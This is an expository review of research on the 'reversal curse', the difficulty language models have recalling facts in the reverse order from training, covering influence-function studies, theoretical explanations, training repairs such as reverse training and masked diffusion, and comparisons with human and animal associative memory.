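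In the 2025 version, Allen-Zhu and Li show GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B still failing on examples of inverse search in October 2024. They say their counterexamples also hold for Gemini 2.0 and for Claude 3.5 and 3.7, but they give no failure rates for any of these models. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) still illustrates the reversal curse with GPT-4's 2023 answers about Tom Cruise. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) lists reverse questions and rare facts among the cases where models are likely to fail.

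So researchers still treat the problem as current. But the 33% for GPT-4 is not an estimate for the leading models of 2026, and neither the survey's example nor Allen-Zhu and Li's remark provides such an estimate. A new measurement would need facts whose order in the training data is known.

### Which training texts affect an answer

A third line of evidence comes from tracing a model's answer back to the training text. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) estimated how much adding a given text to the training data would change the probability of a given completion. They did this without retraining the models, which had up to 52 billion parameters.

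They noticed that the texts with the most influence on "The first President of the United States was George Washington" mentioned the office before the name. To test the effect of order, they made up the prompt "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was" and the completion "Zorald Pfaff", and measured how much various sentences influenced that completion. Reworded sentences had a consistently high influence as long as they kept the meaning and put the name last. When the name came first, influence dropped considerably. Deleting the words about the presidency from such a sentence made no further difference, so the remaining influence came from the name alone, which became slightly more probable because it had appeared in the text.

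Translation showed the same pattern. For a prompt that asked for a Mandarin translation of an English passage, training texts with the English first had much more influence than the same texts with the Mandarin first. Grosse and colleagues report that reversing the order cut the influence at least tenfold, although in one example they print in full, it fell only from 0.116 to 0.030. The Mandarin text alone had an influence of 0.020, so adding the English after it made little difference.

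Unlike the results from the fine-tuning experiments and the synthetic biographies, these come from models that had learned from ordinary text. But the method only approximates, by estimating the effect of small changes around the model's final weights. Grosse and colleagues accept that a model might learn to generalise across word orders in ways the method doesn't capture.

### When the answer is among the options

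The reversal curse doesn't affect statements in the prompt. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) found in *Delving into the Reversal Curse* that models can often pick a name out of a list even when they cannot produce it from a description.

Lin and colleagues fine-tuned six chat models, with between 7 and 13 billion parameters, on the invented people from Berglund and colleagues' first experiment, leaving out the facts that appeared in both orders. They then tested the models with open and multiple-choice questions about each person. Open questions required the model to produce the answer, and its score was the share of the correct answer's words that appeared in the response. Multiple-choice questions offered four options, all from the same group of people, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the six models, as percentages.

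| Order in training | Question | Open | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Description from name | 91.5–97.4 | 65.3–74.7 |
| Name first | Name from description | 0.3–3.9 | 64.8–78.3 |
| Description first | Description from name | 4.9–11.1 | 24.2–28.2 |
| Description first | Name from description | 84.6–94.2 | 22.3–31.4 |

The second row shows that models trained with the name first almost never produced the name from the description, but chose it from four options about 65–78% of the time. Lin and colleagues infer that the models had learned that the name and description belonged to the same person, and that the reversal curse is probably a difficulty with recalling the fact backwards.

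The result also has a more cautious reading. When the options are names, the model can recall the description of each name, in the order it was trained on, and choose the name whose description matches the one in the question. It would then answer correctly without any link from the description to the name.

The last row shows a stranger result. Models trained with the description first could usually produce the name when asked an open question, but they did no better than guessing when the same name was one of four options. If they had learned only which names and descriptions occur together, they should have done equally well on multiple choice after either training order.

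Lin and colleagues attribute this to what they call a *thinking bias*, in which the models start recalling from names when a question concerns a person. This works if the training text gave the name before the description. If the description came first, the models recall nothing useful from the names in the options, and they fail to use the description in the question, which would have led them to the answer.

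To test the idea, Lin and colleagues had four of the models write down the most relevant fact before choosing an option. When a question gave only the description of a person whose training text put the description first, the fact the models wrote began with a name in 70.5–89.0% of cases. Asked who had composed "Abyssal Melodies", one model wrote that it was Xavier Pendleton, one of the wrong options, and then chose him. Lin and colleagues also estimated how much each word contributed to the choice through the attention heads. In the middle and later layers, names contributed more than descriptions, including in questions about real celebrities.

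English sentences about people often begin with a name, so the models' output may partly reflect writing style. The attention measurements are less open to this objection, though they show which words mattered but not what the model recalled from them.

The bias was hard to remove. Training on the description-first facts for 20 passes instead of three still left multiple-choice scores near chance. Adding multiple-choice questions about other invented people to the training data improved scores on questions about those people, but not about the original ones. Lin and colleagues did not establish where the bias comes from or whether the leading commercial models of the time shared it.

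## Why recall runs one way, and what repairs it

When a left-to-right model trains on "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer", "Mary" becomes more probable after "Tom Cruise's mother is", and "Pfeiffer" becomes more probable after "Mary Lee". But because "Tom Cruise" comes before "Pfeiffer", training on this sentence doesn't teach the model to produce "Tom Cruise" from words that include "Pfeiffer".

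This explains why the reverse link gets no direct training, but not why it fails to appear as a by-product of learning the forward one. The weights that produce "Pfeiffer" from "Cruise" contain enough information to recover "Cruise" from "Pfeiffer".

### A memory that could run backwards

A small linear memory of the kind behind ROME shows how recall can run one way. Let (1, 0) stand for Cruise and (0, 1) for Pfeiffer, and let the matrix W have rows (0, 0) and (1, 0). Multiplying W by Cruise's vector k gives Pfeiffer's vector v, so Wk = v as the memory requires. Multiplying W by Pfeiffer's vector gives (0, 0), so the memory does not return Cruise.

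The transpose of W, which swaps its rows and columns, has rows (0, 1) and (0, 0). Multiplying this matrix by Pfeiffer's vector gives (1, 0), which is Cruise. The same four numbers therefore hold the answer to both questions, but a model computing an answer multiplies only by W. Training uses transposed matrices, but only to work out how to adjust the weights.

W itself would need a 1 in its top right corner to map Pfeiffer to Cruise, and the forward fact doesn't put one there. This is why Meng and colleagues needed two ROME edits to change a fact in both directions, one with a key for each name.

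Even the transpose would not reverse every fact. If W stored ten landmarks with the value Seattle, its transpose would map Seattle to the sum of their ten keys.

### What a coherent reasoner would conclude

Bayes' rule gives the reverse answer that follows from a set of forward beliefs. Suppose someone is 90% sure that Cruise's mother is called Mary Lee Pfeiffer. Suppose also that one in a thousand of the people they might have to identify is Cruise, and that anyone else's mother has this name with a probability of one in a million. These figures are invented. On learning that a person's mother is called Mary Lee Pfeiffer, they should calculate

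P(Cruise | name) = (0.9 × 0.001) / (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.000001 × 0.999) ≈ 0.999

They should be about 99.9% certain that the person is Cruise, which is more certain than they were about the forward answer, because the mother's full name is so rare. If they learned only that her first name was Mary, and 1% of other mothers had that name, they should be about 8% certain. A forward belief supports a confident reverse answer only when few other subjects share the same object.

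A language model can fail this test without breaking the rules of probability, because it assigns probabilities to texts rather than to the facts they describe. "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" and "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise" are different texts. The model computes the probability of each text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, and this formula doesn't require one text to be probable when the other is.

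An experimenter could apply Bayes' rule from outside the model. They could ask the model the forward question for each of a thousand celebrities, record the probability of "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" as the answer, and multiply it by that celebrity's prior probability. If the forward link is strong, Cruise should score highest. The information is therefore available from the weights, but getting it this way takes a thousand runs of the model instead of one. A multiple-choice question narrows the search to four names.

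### Weights, objectives and concepts

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, trace the failure to asymmetric weights. In their simplest model, every text consists of two tokens, x and y, and the score for y after x is

score(y after x) = xᵀ Θ y

where Θ is a matrix of weights. The score for x after y is yᵀΘx. The two scores agree for every pair only if Θ equals its own transpose, and ordinary training doesn't make it so.

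When a model with a vocabulary of four tokens, A to D, starts with every weight at zero, each token has a 25% chance of coming next. If the vector for each token is a single 1 among zeros, each weight links one input token to one output token. A training step of size 1 on the text "A B" then adds 0.75 to the weight from A to B and subtracts 0.25 from the other three weights from A. This raises the probability of B after A to about 48%. The weights from B don't change, so the probability of A after B stays at 25%.

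Like Berglund and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues included other pairs in both orders to give the model a chance to learn a general rule. They proved that in a one-layer transformer, under certain assumptions, the probability of the trained order still approaches 100%, while that of the missing order never rises above a random guess. They also trained a 24-layer model on 140 pairs in both orders and 60 in only one. It learned its training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on the 60 missing orders.

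The proof covers three-token facts, with one token per entity and weights that start at zero. The same analysis shows that a model trained separately on "A leads to B" and "B leads to C" doesn't learn to go straight from A to C. On this account, the reversal curse is one case of a wider limit: training strengthens links that appear in the training text, but not links that only follow from them. A training rule that treated both orders alike would not be a good solution, because "John is tall" would also teach the model to write "tall is John".

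In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023) attribute the curse to the training objective, the task a model is scored on during training. They used GLM, a family of models that can learn either by predicting the next token or by filling in blanks using the words on both sides. They trained the same model both ways on the facts about invented people that Berglund and colleagues had written with the name first.

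They also devised BICO, a method that adapts Llama models to blank-filling. During fine-tuning, tokens can attend to later ones, and the model predicts words removed from the text. About half of the training steps still use ordinary next-token prediction, and the model answers questions from left to right as usual. The table shows exact-match accuracy as percentages.

| Model | Training | Description from name (forward) | Name from description (reverse) |
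|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-2B | Next token | 69.3 | 0.0 |
| GLM-2B | Blank-filling | 72.0 | 88.0 |
| GLM-10B | Next token | 72.0 | 0.0 |
| GLM-10B | Blank-filling | 63.3 | 74.0 |
| Llama-7B | Next token | 67.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama-7B | BICO | 69.7 | 68.3 |
| Llama-13B | Next token | 58.7 | 0.0 |
| Llama-13B | BICO | 66.0 | 71.7 |

The reverse scores can exceed the forward ones because names are easier to reproduce exactly. The objective matters, since the same models fail under one and succeed under the other, but it isn't the whole explanation. When the training text gave the description first, neither blank-filling nor BICO repaired the reverse direction. BICO made the right description more probable, but the models still rarely produced it. BICO also did little for mathematics problems that give the answer and ask for an unknown in the question, raising accuracy from 5.3% to 6.5%.

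Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, asked why a model that has seen thousands of facts in both orders doesn't learn a general rule for reversing them. They found that left-to-right transformers can learn one if each entity has its own single vector instead of a name made of tokens. They trained models on some facts in both orders and others in only one, then tested them on the missing orders. The score was the mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 for a correct answer ranked first, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third, and so on. Models with 1 to 18 layers scored from 0.81 to 0.975.

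These scores somewhat overstate performance, because Wang and Sun report the best result from any point in a training run of three million steps. Even so, they are hard to reconcile with the failure of the 24-layer model of Zhu and colleagues, whose entities were also single tokens. Wang and Sun used at least 2,500 entities to teach the rule, far more than the 140 pairs in the other experiment, which may explain part of the difference.

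They think the usual failure occurs because names interfere with *binding*, the process of joining information from different parts of a network into one representation of a thing. One difficulty is that a model recognises a subject in its lower layers and prepares an answer in its upper layers, so it may represent Pfeiffer one way when reading the name and in an unrelated way when producing it. Facts learned with one representation would then not help the model when it uses the other.

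The second difficulty is entanglement. Let α and β be the activations of an MLP's middle units for two entities, a and b, and let g(a) and g(b) be the gradients, which show how the training error changes with each entity's representation. A training step of size η changes the representation of a by

Δa = −η (α · α) g(a) − η (α · β) g(b)

The second term is a correction meant for b. Suppose a and b are people who share a first name, so their activations overlap, with α = (1, 1, 0) and β = (0, 1, 1). Then α · α = 2 and α · β = 1, so the representation of a moves in the direction meant for b with half the weight of its move in the direction meant for a. If the activations did not overlap, the second term would be zero.

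Wang and Sun built a model that predicts the representation of the next entity instead of the tokens in its name. It learned to reverse many facts, but did worse with deeper networks and when more entities shared parts of their names, which fits the idea of entanglement. The design also requires researchers to know in advance where the network represents each entity.

The three explanations are largely compatible. Asymmetric weights and the training objective explain why learning a fact in one direction doesn't also create the reverse link, while problems with binding may explain why models don't make up for this by learning a general rule.

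### Adding the missing order to the training data

The most direct repair is to train the model on text in which B comes before A, but rarer facts may appear on the internet only once or twice, and so perhaps never in that order. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues therefore train on every text twice, once as written and once backwards (*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, 2024). Simply reversing the words would turn "Tom Cruise's mother" into something like "mother's Cruise Tom", so one version of the method keeps names intact, and another cuts the text at random into short segments and reverses only their order.

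Golovneva and colleagues tested both versions by fine-tuning Llama-2 7B on facts about invented people. Both worked well for facts with the name first. Accuracy on producing the name from the description rose from 0% to 89.7% with names kept intact, and to 99.0% with random segments. For facts with the description first, accuracy on producing the description from the name rose from 4.0% to only 6.0% with names kept intact, but to 70.0% with random segments. Descriptions are longer than names, and keeping names intact doesn't keep descriptions together. Accuracy in the trained order barely fell.

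The gains were much smaller in pretraining. Golovneva and colleagues trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on ordinary text, then gave them the name of a celebrity's parent and asked for the celebrity. With ten attempts per question, the standard model succeeded 3.9% of the time and the best reverse-trained model 10.4%. Both used the same amount of computation, so the reverse-trained model was trained on only half as much distinct text. It averaged 47.6% on standard tests, compared with 49.4% for the standard model. The random-segment version averaged 48.8% on those tests but succeeded on only 6.6% of the questions about parents.

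Reverse training also leaves gaps. On the invented biographies from *Physics of Language Models*, a model trained this way gave a person's full name with about 99% accuracy when it had all six facts about them, but scored close to zero when it had only the birth date. When Golovneva and colleagues asked for the last name alone, the model trained with names kept intact scored 0.3%, apparently because it could produce the last name only after writing the first name.

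Another method uses models' ability to reverse statements in their prompts. Lampinen and colleagues (2025), cited by Coda-Forno and colleagues, put training statements in a model's prompt, had it write out what followed from them, and added these inferences to the fine-tuning data. If the model infers "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise" from the original statement, later training includes the reverse order without anyone writing it by hand. This stores in the weights an inference the model could already make in context, but the weights still don't reverse facts on their own. Wang and Sun similarly object that data augmentation in general avoids the problem.

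### Filling in blanks

Blank-filling training can hide A in the sentence "A is B", so that the model has to produce A from B. This gives the exercise "___ is B", but a reverse question has the form "B is ___". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* points out that the training objective alone doesn't explain why practice on the first form should help with the second.

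*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* offers an explanation for a one-layer model. Masked diffusion models learn by restoring words removed at random from a text, and they write by filling in a sequence of blanks. In the one-layer version, the amount that B contributes to the score for A is

contribution = α × Y(A, B)

Here α is the attention from the blank to B, and Y(A, B) is how strongly B supports A as an answer. In most current models, position affects only the attention, so Y(A, B) is the same wherever B appears. Suppose Y(A, B) is 5, and α is 0.6 when B comes after the blank and 0.3 when B comes before it. The contributions are 3.0 and 1.5. If training on "___ is B" raises Y(A, B) to 6, they become 3.6 and 1.8, so the training also helps with the reverse question. Training a left-to-right model on "A is B" strengthens Y(B, A) instead, which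 doesn't help fill either blank.

The paper tested this account by changing how a one-layer model represents position. With ten-token sequences, a method that mixes position into the content of each token gave 11.5% accuracy in the untrained order. RoPE, a common method that affects only attention, gave 43.1%, and ALiBi, which adjusts attention according to the distance between tokens, gave 99.8%. All three models scored above 98% in the trained order, so they differed mainly in how well they transferred what they had learned.

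Larger models showed the same advantage for blank-filling. The next table gives accuracy after fine-tuning on facts stated in only one order. LLaDA and Dream are masked diffusion models, and the other three predict the next token. In the last column, the training text named the parent first, and the question named the child and asked for the parent.

| Model | Wikidata facts, forward | Wikidata facts, reverse | Parent from child, reverse |
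|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 92.3 | 81.5 | 48.3 |
| Dream-7B | 83.0 | 35.0 | 50.0 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 87.3 | 2.8 | 15.9 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 89.8 | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| Qwen-3.5 4B | 100.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 |

The facts are real, so some may have appeared in both orders in the pretraining data. This makes the near-zero scores more striking, especially for Qwen-3.5, which was designed for reasoning. Dream may have done worse on Wikidata facts because its developers started from a left-to-right model. The mathematical guarantees apply only to one layer, and the theory doesn't explain how a model learns that "parent of" is the inverse of "child of".

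### The identity bridge

In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove that adding statements that seem to contain no information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice", to the training data can be enough for a one-layer transformer to learn the reverse of a fact. This challenges a conclusion that Zhu and colleagues' proof might suggest, that a left-to-right model can't reverse a fact unless its training includes the reverse order.

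The matrix W from the start of this section shows why in simplified form. With the forward fact alone, its rows are (0, 0) and (1, 0). Identity statements require Cruise to lead to Cruise and Pfeiffer to lead to Pfeiffer, so the rows become (1, r) and (1, 1), where r is the reverse link. In Ma and colleagues' model, training tends towards the matrix that fits the data with the smallest *nuclear norm*, the sum of its singular values. A matrix made of one repeated pattern has a low nuclear norm for its size. With r = 0, the norm is √5 (about 2.24). With r = 1, the rows are identical and the norm is 2, so training tends to include the reverse link.

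Without the identity statements, a matrix that holds only the forward link has a lower norm (1) than one that holds both links (2), so nothing in training favors adding the reverse link.

Making this work in a real language model took more effort. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on 100 randomly matched couples. Adding the plain statement "The name of Alice is Alice" did not help. Questions such as "The wife of Alice's husband is?", with the answer "Alice", worked better. When they combined these with questions that gave Bob's name as "Bob" and with six copies of each forward fact, accuracy on "The wife of Bob is?" rose from about zero to about 50%. A similar method worked nearly as well for parents and children.

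The result depends on name length and training settings. Accuracy was nearly 100% when names were one token long (in this experiment, numbers) but about 10% when they were three tokens long. This fits Wang and Sun's view that multi-token names are part of the problem. Accuracy also varied between 12% and 55% with the strength of weight decay, which keeps weights small during training. Some models learned a shortcut instead and answered "Bob" when asked for Bob's wife, because the training examples had rewarded copying a name from the question.

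### Whether a repaired model has one entry or two

A repaired model might use a single representation of the fact in both directions, or it might have learned a second link alongside the first. Coda-Forno and colleagues looked inside models to distinguish these possibilities. They write a trained fact as "A > B", where A is the *source* and B is the *target*, and the reverse question as "B < ___".

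Two repairs have been compared with ordinary next-token prediction. *Masked language modelling*, the method used to train BERT, teaches a model to fill in blanks. *Masked fine-tuning* adapts this to left-to-right models by placing a copy of the statement, with parts blanked out, before the complete statement. For example, the model is given "___ > B" and learns to write "A > B" after it. At test time, it is given an ordinary reverse question.

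Coda-Forno and colleagues used four sets of invented facts. They trained small models from scratch on the first, *Simple Reversal*, which has 1,000 entities and 20 relations. The second compares nonsense things, as in "femp are more dangerous than glon", the third contains Berglund and colleagues' invented people, and the fourth arranges nonsense categories in a hierarchy. On these three, they fine-tuned BERT-Large (340 million parameters) and Gemma-3 4B. The training data gave many facts in both orders, and they tested the models on the missing order of the rest. Models trained with next-token prediction scored close to zero on all four sets.

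They then repeated the training without ever blanking out the source, but still had the model fill in the relation and the target. The table gives reverse accuracy, as percentages, for the three sets where this test was possible.

| Facts | Masked language modelling | Masked fine-tuning | Source never blanked out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Reversal | 100 | 99.5 | 0 |
| Nonsense comparisons | 60.2 | 16.7 | 0 |
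| Invented people | 86.4 | 45.0 | 0 |

Attention to both sides is therefore not enough. In the masked fine-tuning version, the model wrote out the source, A, as part of the complete statement, but it could copy A from the preceding text. It was not trained to produce A from B when A was missing.

The same limit applies in the forward direction. When Coda-Forno and colleagues trained a blank-filling model on "A > B" without ever blanking out B, it scored 0% on "A > ___", although B had been visible in every example. The model had learned to use B to predict A, but not to predict B itself. Learning to produce the source was not always enough either, since on Simple Reversal, masked language modelling worked reliably only when training blanked out both the source and the target.

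The repaired models had learned more than an association between A and B. If they had only linked the two words, they would have completed "glon are more dangerous than ___" with "femp", which is false in the invented world. They never gave this answer, and they produced A from B only when the relation was right.

To see how the models stored the two directions, Coda-Forno and colleagues measured the angle between the activations of MLP units for "A > ___" and "B < ___" at the position where each answer was due, averaged over 20 facts. The activations should have been close if both questions used one representation of the fact, but they were far apart in both kinds of model. In BERT, they were about as far apart as those for unrelated facts.

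The forward and reverse activations could be far apart and still be related in a regular way, such as by a fixed offset between any fact and its reverse. To test this, Coda-Forno and colleagues subtracted the reverse activations from the forward ones and trained a linear classifier to tell these differences from those between two separate facts. In the model with masked fine-tuning, the classifier could not distinguish reversals from pairs of unrelated facts. In BERT, it mostly confused reversals with pairs of facts about the same source. The researchers conclude that each repair gives the model two separate entries for a fact, one for each direction.

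The evidence for this conclusion is suggestive but thin. The models are small, and BERT-Large and Gemma differ in much more than their training objective. A linear classifier could miss a more complicated connection between the two directions. The activations were also taken from a position where they help to produce B in one case and A in the other, so they would probably differ even if both drew on a shared representation earlier in the network. The two measurements also conflict on which kind of model groups facts more closely by source.

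There are some signs that models can share more than this between directions. The diffusion theory describes a single stored quantity that serves two word orders, "___ is B" and "B is ___", but both require the model to produce A from B. The model could still have a separate entry for producing B from A, so the theory is not evidence of an entry shared between directions. Golovneva and colleagues' reverse training also gives the model practice in producing A after B, so its success is not evidence of a shared entry either.

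The identity bridge is a better candidate. Its training questions have Alice as the answer but never name Bob. To answer "The wife of Bob is?", the model has to apply what it learned about "Alice's husband" to "Bob", which suggests that the two expressions lead to a common representation. Ma and colleagues did not look for this representation inside the 1-billion-parameter model. Wang and Sun's models also reversed facts without training on those reverse links, but only after the researchers gave each entity a single vector.

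Coda-Forno and colleagues accept that a model may have generalised in its behaviour, however it stores the fact, if it answers in both directions and only when the relation is right. They suggest that future training methods should link the two directions, for example by requiring forward and reverse answers to agree.

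## One-way recall in people and other animals

People also find some things harder to recall backwards. Berglund and colleagues made this comparison, noting that people recite the alphabet more slowly in reverse and citing experiments on forward and backward recall by Li and Lewandowsky (1995), Thomas and colleagues (2003) and others. But these findings concern memorised sequences, while a fact like "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" links only two things. Psychologists have studied such links separately, with quite different results from those for sequences. They used pairs of words with people, and pairs of pictures, shapes and sounds with both people and animals.

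### Ordered lists

People tend to recall lists in forward order even when they are free to recall the words in any order. After recalling one word, they are about twice as likely to go on to the word that followed it on the list as to the word that came before it. Kahana, in *Associative symmetry and memory theory*, reports that this holds for short and long lists, fast and slow presentation, and younger and older people. Kahana and Caplan (2002), in *Associative asymmetry in probed recall of series lists*, found a forward advantage in triples of words as well as in longer lists.

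GPT-4 showed the same forward advantage, apparently more strongly, when Allen-Zhu and Li asked it for neighbouring sentences in *Pride and Prejudice*. People can still work out a backward answer by recalling the sequence forwards. To find the letter before Q, someone can recite the alphabet from M to Q, much as GPT-4 could find the previous Bible verse by counting. A correct backward answer therefore isn't always evidence that the link is stored in that direction.

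### Pairs of words

In the standard experiment, people study pairs of unrelated words. The experimenter later gives them the first word and asks for the second (forward recall), or gives them the second and asks for the first (backward recall). In the early twentieth century, most psychologists thought of learning as attaching a response to a stimulus, so they expected people to do better at forward recall. In 1962, Asch and Ebenholtz proposed instead that people combine the two words into a single unit, which either word can bring back. On their account, earlier experiments had found a forward advantage because learners had practised producing the second word of each pair but not the first.

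Kahana tested 15 students on six lists of 12 word pairs, such as "journey" and "worship". The students saw each pair for two seconds at a time and read it aloud from left to right. Some pairs appeared once, others three or five times. After a pattern-comparison task, the students had to say the missing word of each pair. The table shows how often they succeeded on the first test.

| Times the pair appeared | Second word from first | First word from second |
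|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.9% | 33.6% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 64.4% |
| 5 | 73.2% | 71.8% |

After seeing a pair once, the students could recall it backwards a third of the time. The largest GPT-3 almost never reversed a fact, although its training data included 30 wordings of each one.

Equal averages don't prove that people store a pair as one unit. They might form two separate links, with the forward one stronger for some pairs and the backward one stronger for others. Kahana therefore tested every pair twice, sometimes in the same direction and sometimes in opposite directions, and measured how well the two results agreed using a statistic called Yule's Q:

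Q = (ad − bc) / (ad + bc)

Here a is the number of pairs a student recalled on both tests, b the number they recalled only on the first, c the number they recalled only on the second, and d the number they recalled on neither. Q is 0 if the results of the two tests are unrelated. If a student recalled 50 pairs on both tests, 40 on neither and 5 on each test alone, Q would be (2,000 − 25) / (2,000 + 25), or about 0.98.

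Q averaged 0.91 when the second test reversed the question and 0.88 when it repeated the question. Some agreement would be expected because students pay more attention to some pairs than to others. But if the forward and backward links varied independently, agreement should have been lower when the direction changed, and it wasn't. Kahana concludes that the associations are either symmetrical or very highly correlated, so the results would also fit two separate links that people always form together.

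Kahana describes these possibilities with a matrix memory like the one that stored Cruise and Pfeiffer. If a and b are now the vectors for the two words, studying the pair adds

γ₁ b aᵀ + γ₂ a bᵀ

to the matrix, where γ₁ is the strength of the forward link and γ₂ that of the backward link. With (1, 0) for Cruise and (0, 1) for Pfeiffer, the matrix has rows (0, γ₂) and (γ₁, 0). The two strengths vary separately if the links are independent, and are always equal if the association is symmetrical. In the earlier example, the forward fact left γ₂ at zero. People who study a pair evidently end up with both.

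### Where the symmetry breaks down

Some differences between forward and backward recall come from the words themselves rather than the order of study. For example, nouns are better cues for adjectives than the reverse, whichever came first. Practice also matters, as Asch and Ebenholtz suggested, because repeatedly producing a word makes it easier to recall. Both effects could make foreign vocabulary easier to recall in one direction than the other. Someone who has only translated French words into English has had little practice producing the French words, which are also less familiar to begin with.

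Other differences do depend on the order of study. In a 1970 experiment that Kahana describes, Wollen, Fox and Lowry showed people one pair per second and had them read the words aloud, which left little chance to rehearse silently. Partway through learning, the people tested forwards remembered more than those tested backwards. Also in 1970, Waugh gave people 15 rounds of forward practice on pairs they had already learned. Their answers became faster, but slowed almost to the original speed when she reversed the questions. Kahana notes that when experimenters find a difference in recall, it is typically below 10%.

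People recall pairs of words with related meanings differently from unrelated pairs. In *Semantic knowledge influences whether novel episodic associations are represented symmetrically or asymmetrically*, Popov, Zhang and colleagues (2019) had people study related pairs, such as "bird" and "flock", and unrelated pairs, such as "water" and "bus". They tested every pair repeatedly, switching the direction of recall each time and showing the correct answer after each response.

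In their second experiment, with 30 people, accuracy on unrelated pairs rose by 24 percentage points from the first test to the second, so forward practice helped backward recall. For related pairs, the rise was only 3 points and not statistically significant. Accuracy on these pairs could still improve, since it rose by 9 points on the third test, which returned to the forward direction. Popov and colleagues conclude that people store a related pair as two separate associations that can be strengthened independently.

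Coda-Forno and colleagues drew a similar conclusion about the language models they had repaired. Unlike those models, people in Popov and colleagues' experiments did about equally well on the first forward and first backward tests, so they seem to have formed both associations when they first studied the pair. They may have guessed some of their early correct answers, because "bird" is a plausible answer to "flock" even for someone who has forgotten the list. It is also unclear which kind of pair is a better model for facts. The names "Tom Cruise" and "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" are unrelated until someone learns that she is his mother, which then connects them in a meaningful way.

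### Labels and objects

Learning what a word or symbol refers to seems to require recall in both directions. A child who learns the word "dog" has to think of dogs when they hear the word, and of the word when they see a dog. Murray Sidman and his colleagues made symmetry (going from B to A after learning to go from A to B) one of their three tests for whether a learner treats different things as equivalent, along with reflexivity (matching a thing to itself) and transitivity (going from A to C by way of B).

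Researchers usually tested symmetry with a matching task. An animal sees a sample, such as a triangle, and gets a reward for choosing a particular picture from two options. The experimenter later tests the reverse by showing the picture as the sample and offering the triangle as one of the options. In 1982, Sidman and colleagues found no symmetry in rhesus monkeys or baboons, and later reviews of animal experiments found that successes were rare.

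An animal might learn the reverse link but fail to act on it, so van Kerkoerle, Pape and colleagues (2025), in *Brain areas for reversible symbolic reference*, looked for signs of surprise in the brain. In their first experiment, 31 people and two macaques learned four pairs, each a picture and a spoken nonsense word. During training, two pairs always began with the picture and two with the word. The researchers then scanned the learners' brains while presenting correct and incorrect pairs in both orders. A stronger response to incorrect pairs in the trained order meant that the learners had learned the pairs, and a stronger response to incorrect pairs in the opposite order suggested that they had also learned the reverse link.

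After three days of short training sessions, people reacted to incorrect pairs in both orders, with no significant difference between the orders. The macaques showed no learning at that stage. After two more weeks and about 960 more presentations of each pair, the macaques reacted to incorrect pairs only in the trained order.

Spoken French nonsense words may be hard for macaques to learn from, so van Kerkoerle and colleagues ran a second experiment that used abstract shapes instead and made the size of the reward depend on the picture. Three macaques, one of them from the first experiment, now learned the pairs after three days, but again reacted only in the trained order. In some brain areas, the difference between the two orders was statistically significant, which is better evidence than failing to detect a reverse effect.

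The study included only four macaques, and the adult humans had spent their lives learning words, letters and numbers. An earlier experiment from the same laboratory suggests that such experience isn't necessary, because infants of four to five months also reacted to incorrect pairs in both orders.

Chartier and Fagot (2022) made a different objection. They reviewed 37 studies of symmetry in humans and argued that nearly all had helped the participants, by showing the two items at the same time or by giving instructions that hinted at both directions. Navarro and Wasserman (2025), in *Humans exhibit associative symmetry in the absence of backward training*, designed a task in which reversing a pair would lead to mistakes. For instance, if pattern 5 was the right choice for object 5, the right choice for pattern 5 was object 8. On some trials object 5 appeared as the wrong option, which should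 tempt anyone who had learned the first pair in both directions.

In the version where the sample disappeared one second before the options appeared, 20 people chose correctly on 58% of trials where reversing a pair would mislead them and on 75% of trials where it would not. Guessing would give 50%. All but two people did worse on the misleading trials. People therefore seem to reverse pairs even when doing so leads them to wrong answers.

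### Animals that passed

Van Kerkoerle and colleagues mention reports that a California sea lion, a beluga whale and possibly one baboon out of 20 could reverse pairs they had learned. They suggest that some of these animals may have learned to reverse new pairs through long training on other pairs in both directions. Even the chimpanzee Ai, known for learning numerals and symbols for colours and objects, at first needed separate training in each direction.

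Another study with 20 baboons found a weaker effect. The baboons learned pairs of shapes to above 80% accuracy but scored only 54% when the order was reversed, with 50% expected by chance. They then learned reversed pairs slightly better when the experimenters kept the original partners than when they mixed them up. Some trace of the reverse link must therefore have existed, though it was too weak to show in the first scores. Berglund and colleagues found no comparable trace in GPT-3.

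In 2005, Frank and Wasserman found that pigeons were more likely to show symmetry if they also practised matching each picture to itself, and Navarro and Wasserman cite similar findings in chimpanzees. Urcuioli proposed that a pigeon may treat a picture as one thing when it is the sample and as another when it is an option. Matching the picture to itself would then connect the two. This is very similar to Wang and Sun's account of how models represent names and to the identity bridge, which also adds training that leads from a thing to itself. The resemblance may be superficial, however, and the method is unreliable in animals too. It doesn't readily produce symmetry in pigeons when they must choose between two options.

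None of these tests with pictures and symbols requires backward recall. Someone who has learned to go from pictures to words could hear a word, see the wrong picture, recall that picture's own word and notice the mismatch. The same forward recall works for choosing between two options. The closest comparison with language models is therefore the multiple-choice test, where models trained with the name first did much better than chance. Kahana's students had to produce the missing word, so their results are better evidence that people recall in both directions.

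### Studying a pair and training on a sentence

The students also had advantages that the models lacked. They knew the test might go in either direction. In the two seconds that "journey" and "worship" were on the screen, they could picture a scene that contained both, think of a reason to connect them, or silently repeat the words in reverse order, which in effect meant studying the pair in both orders.

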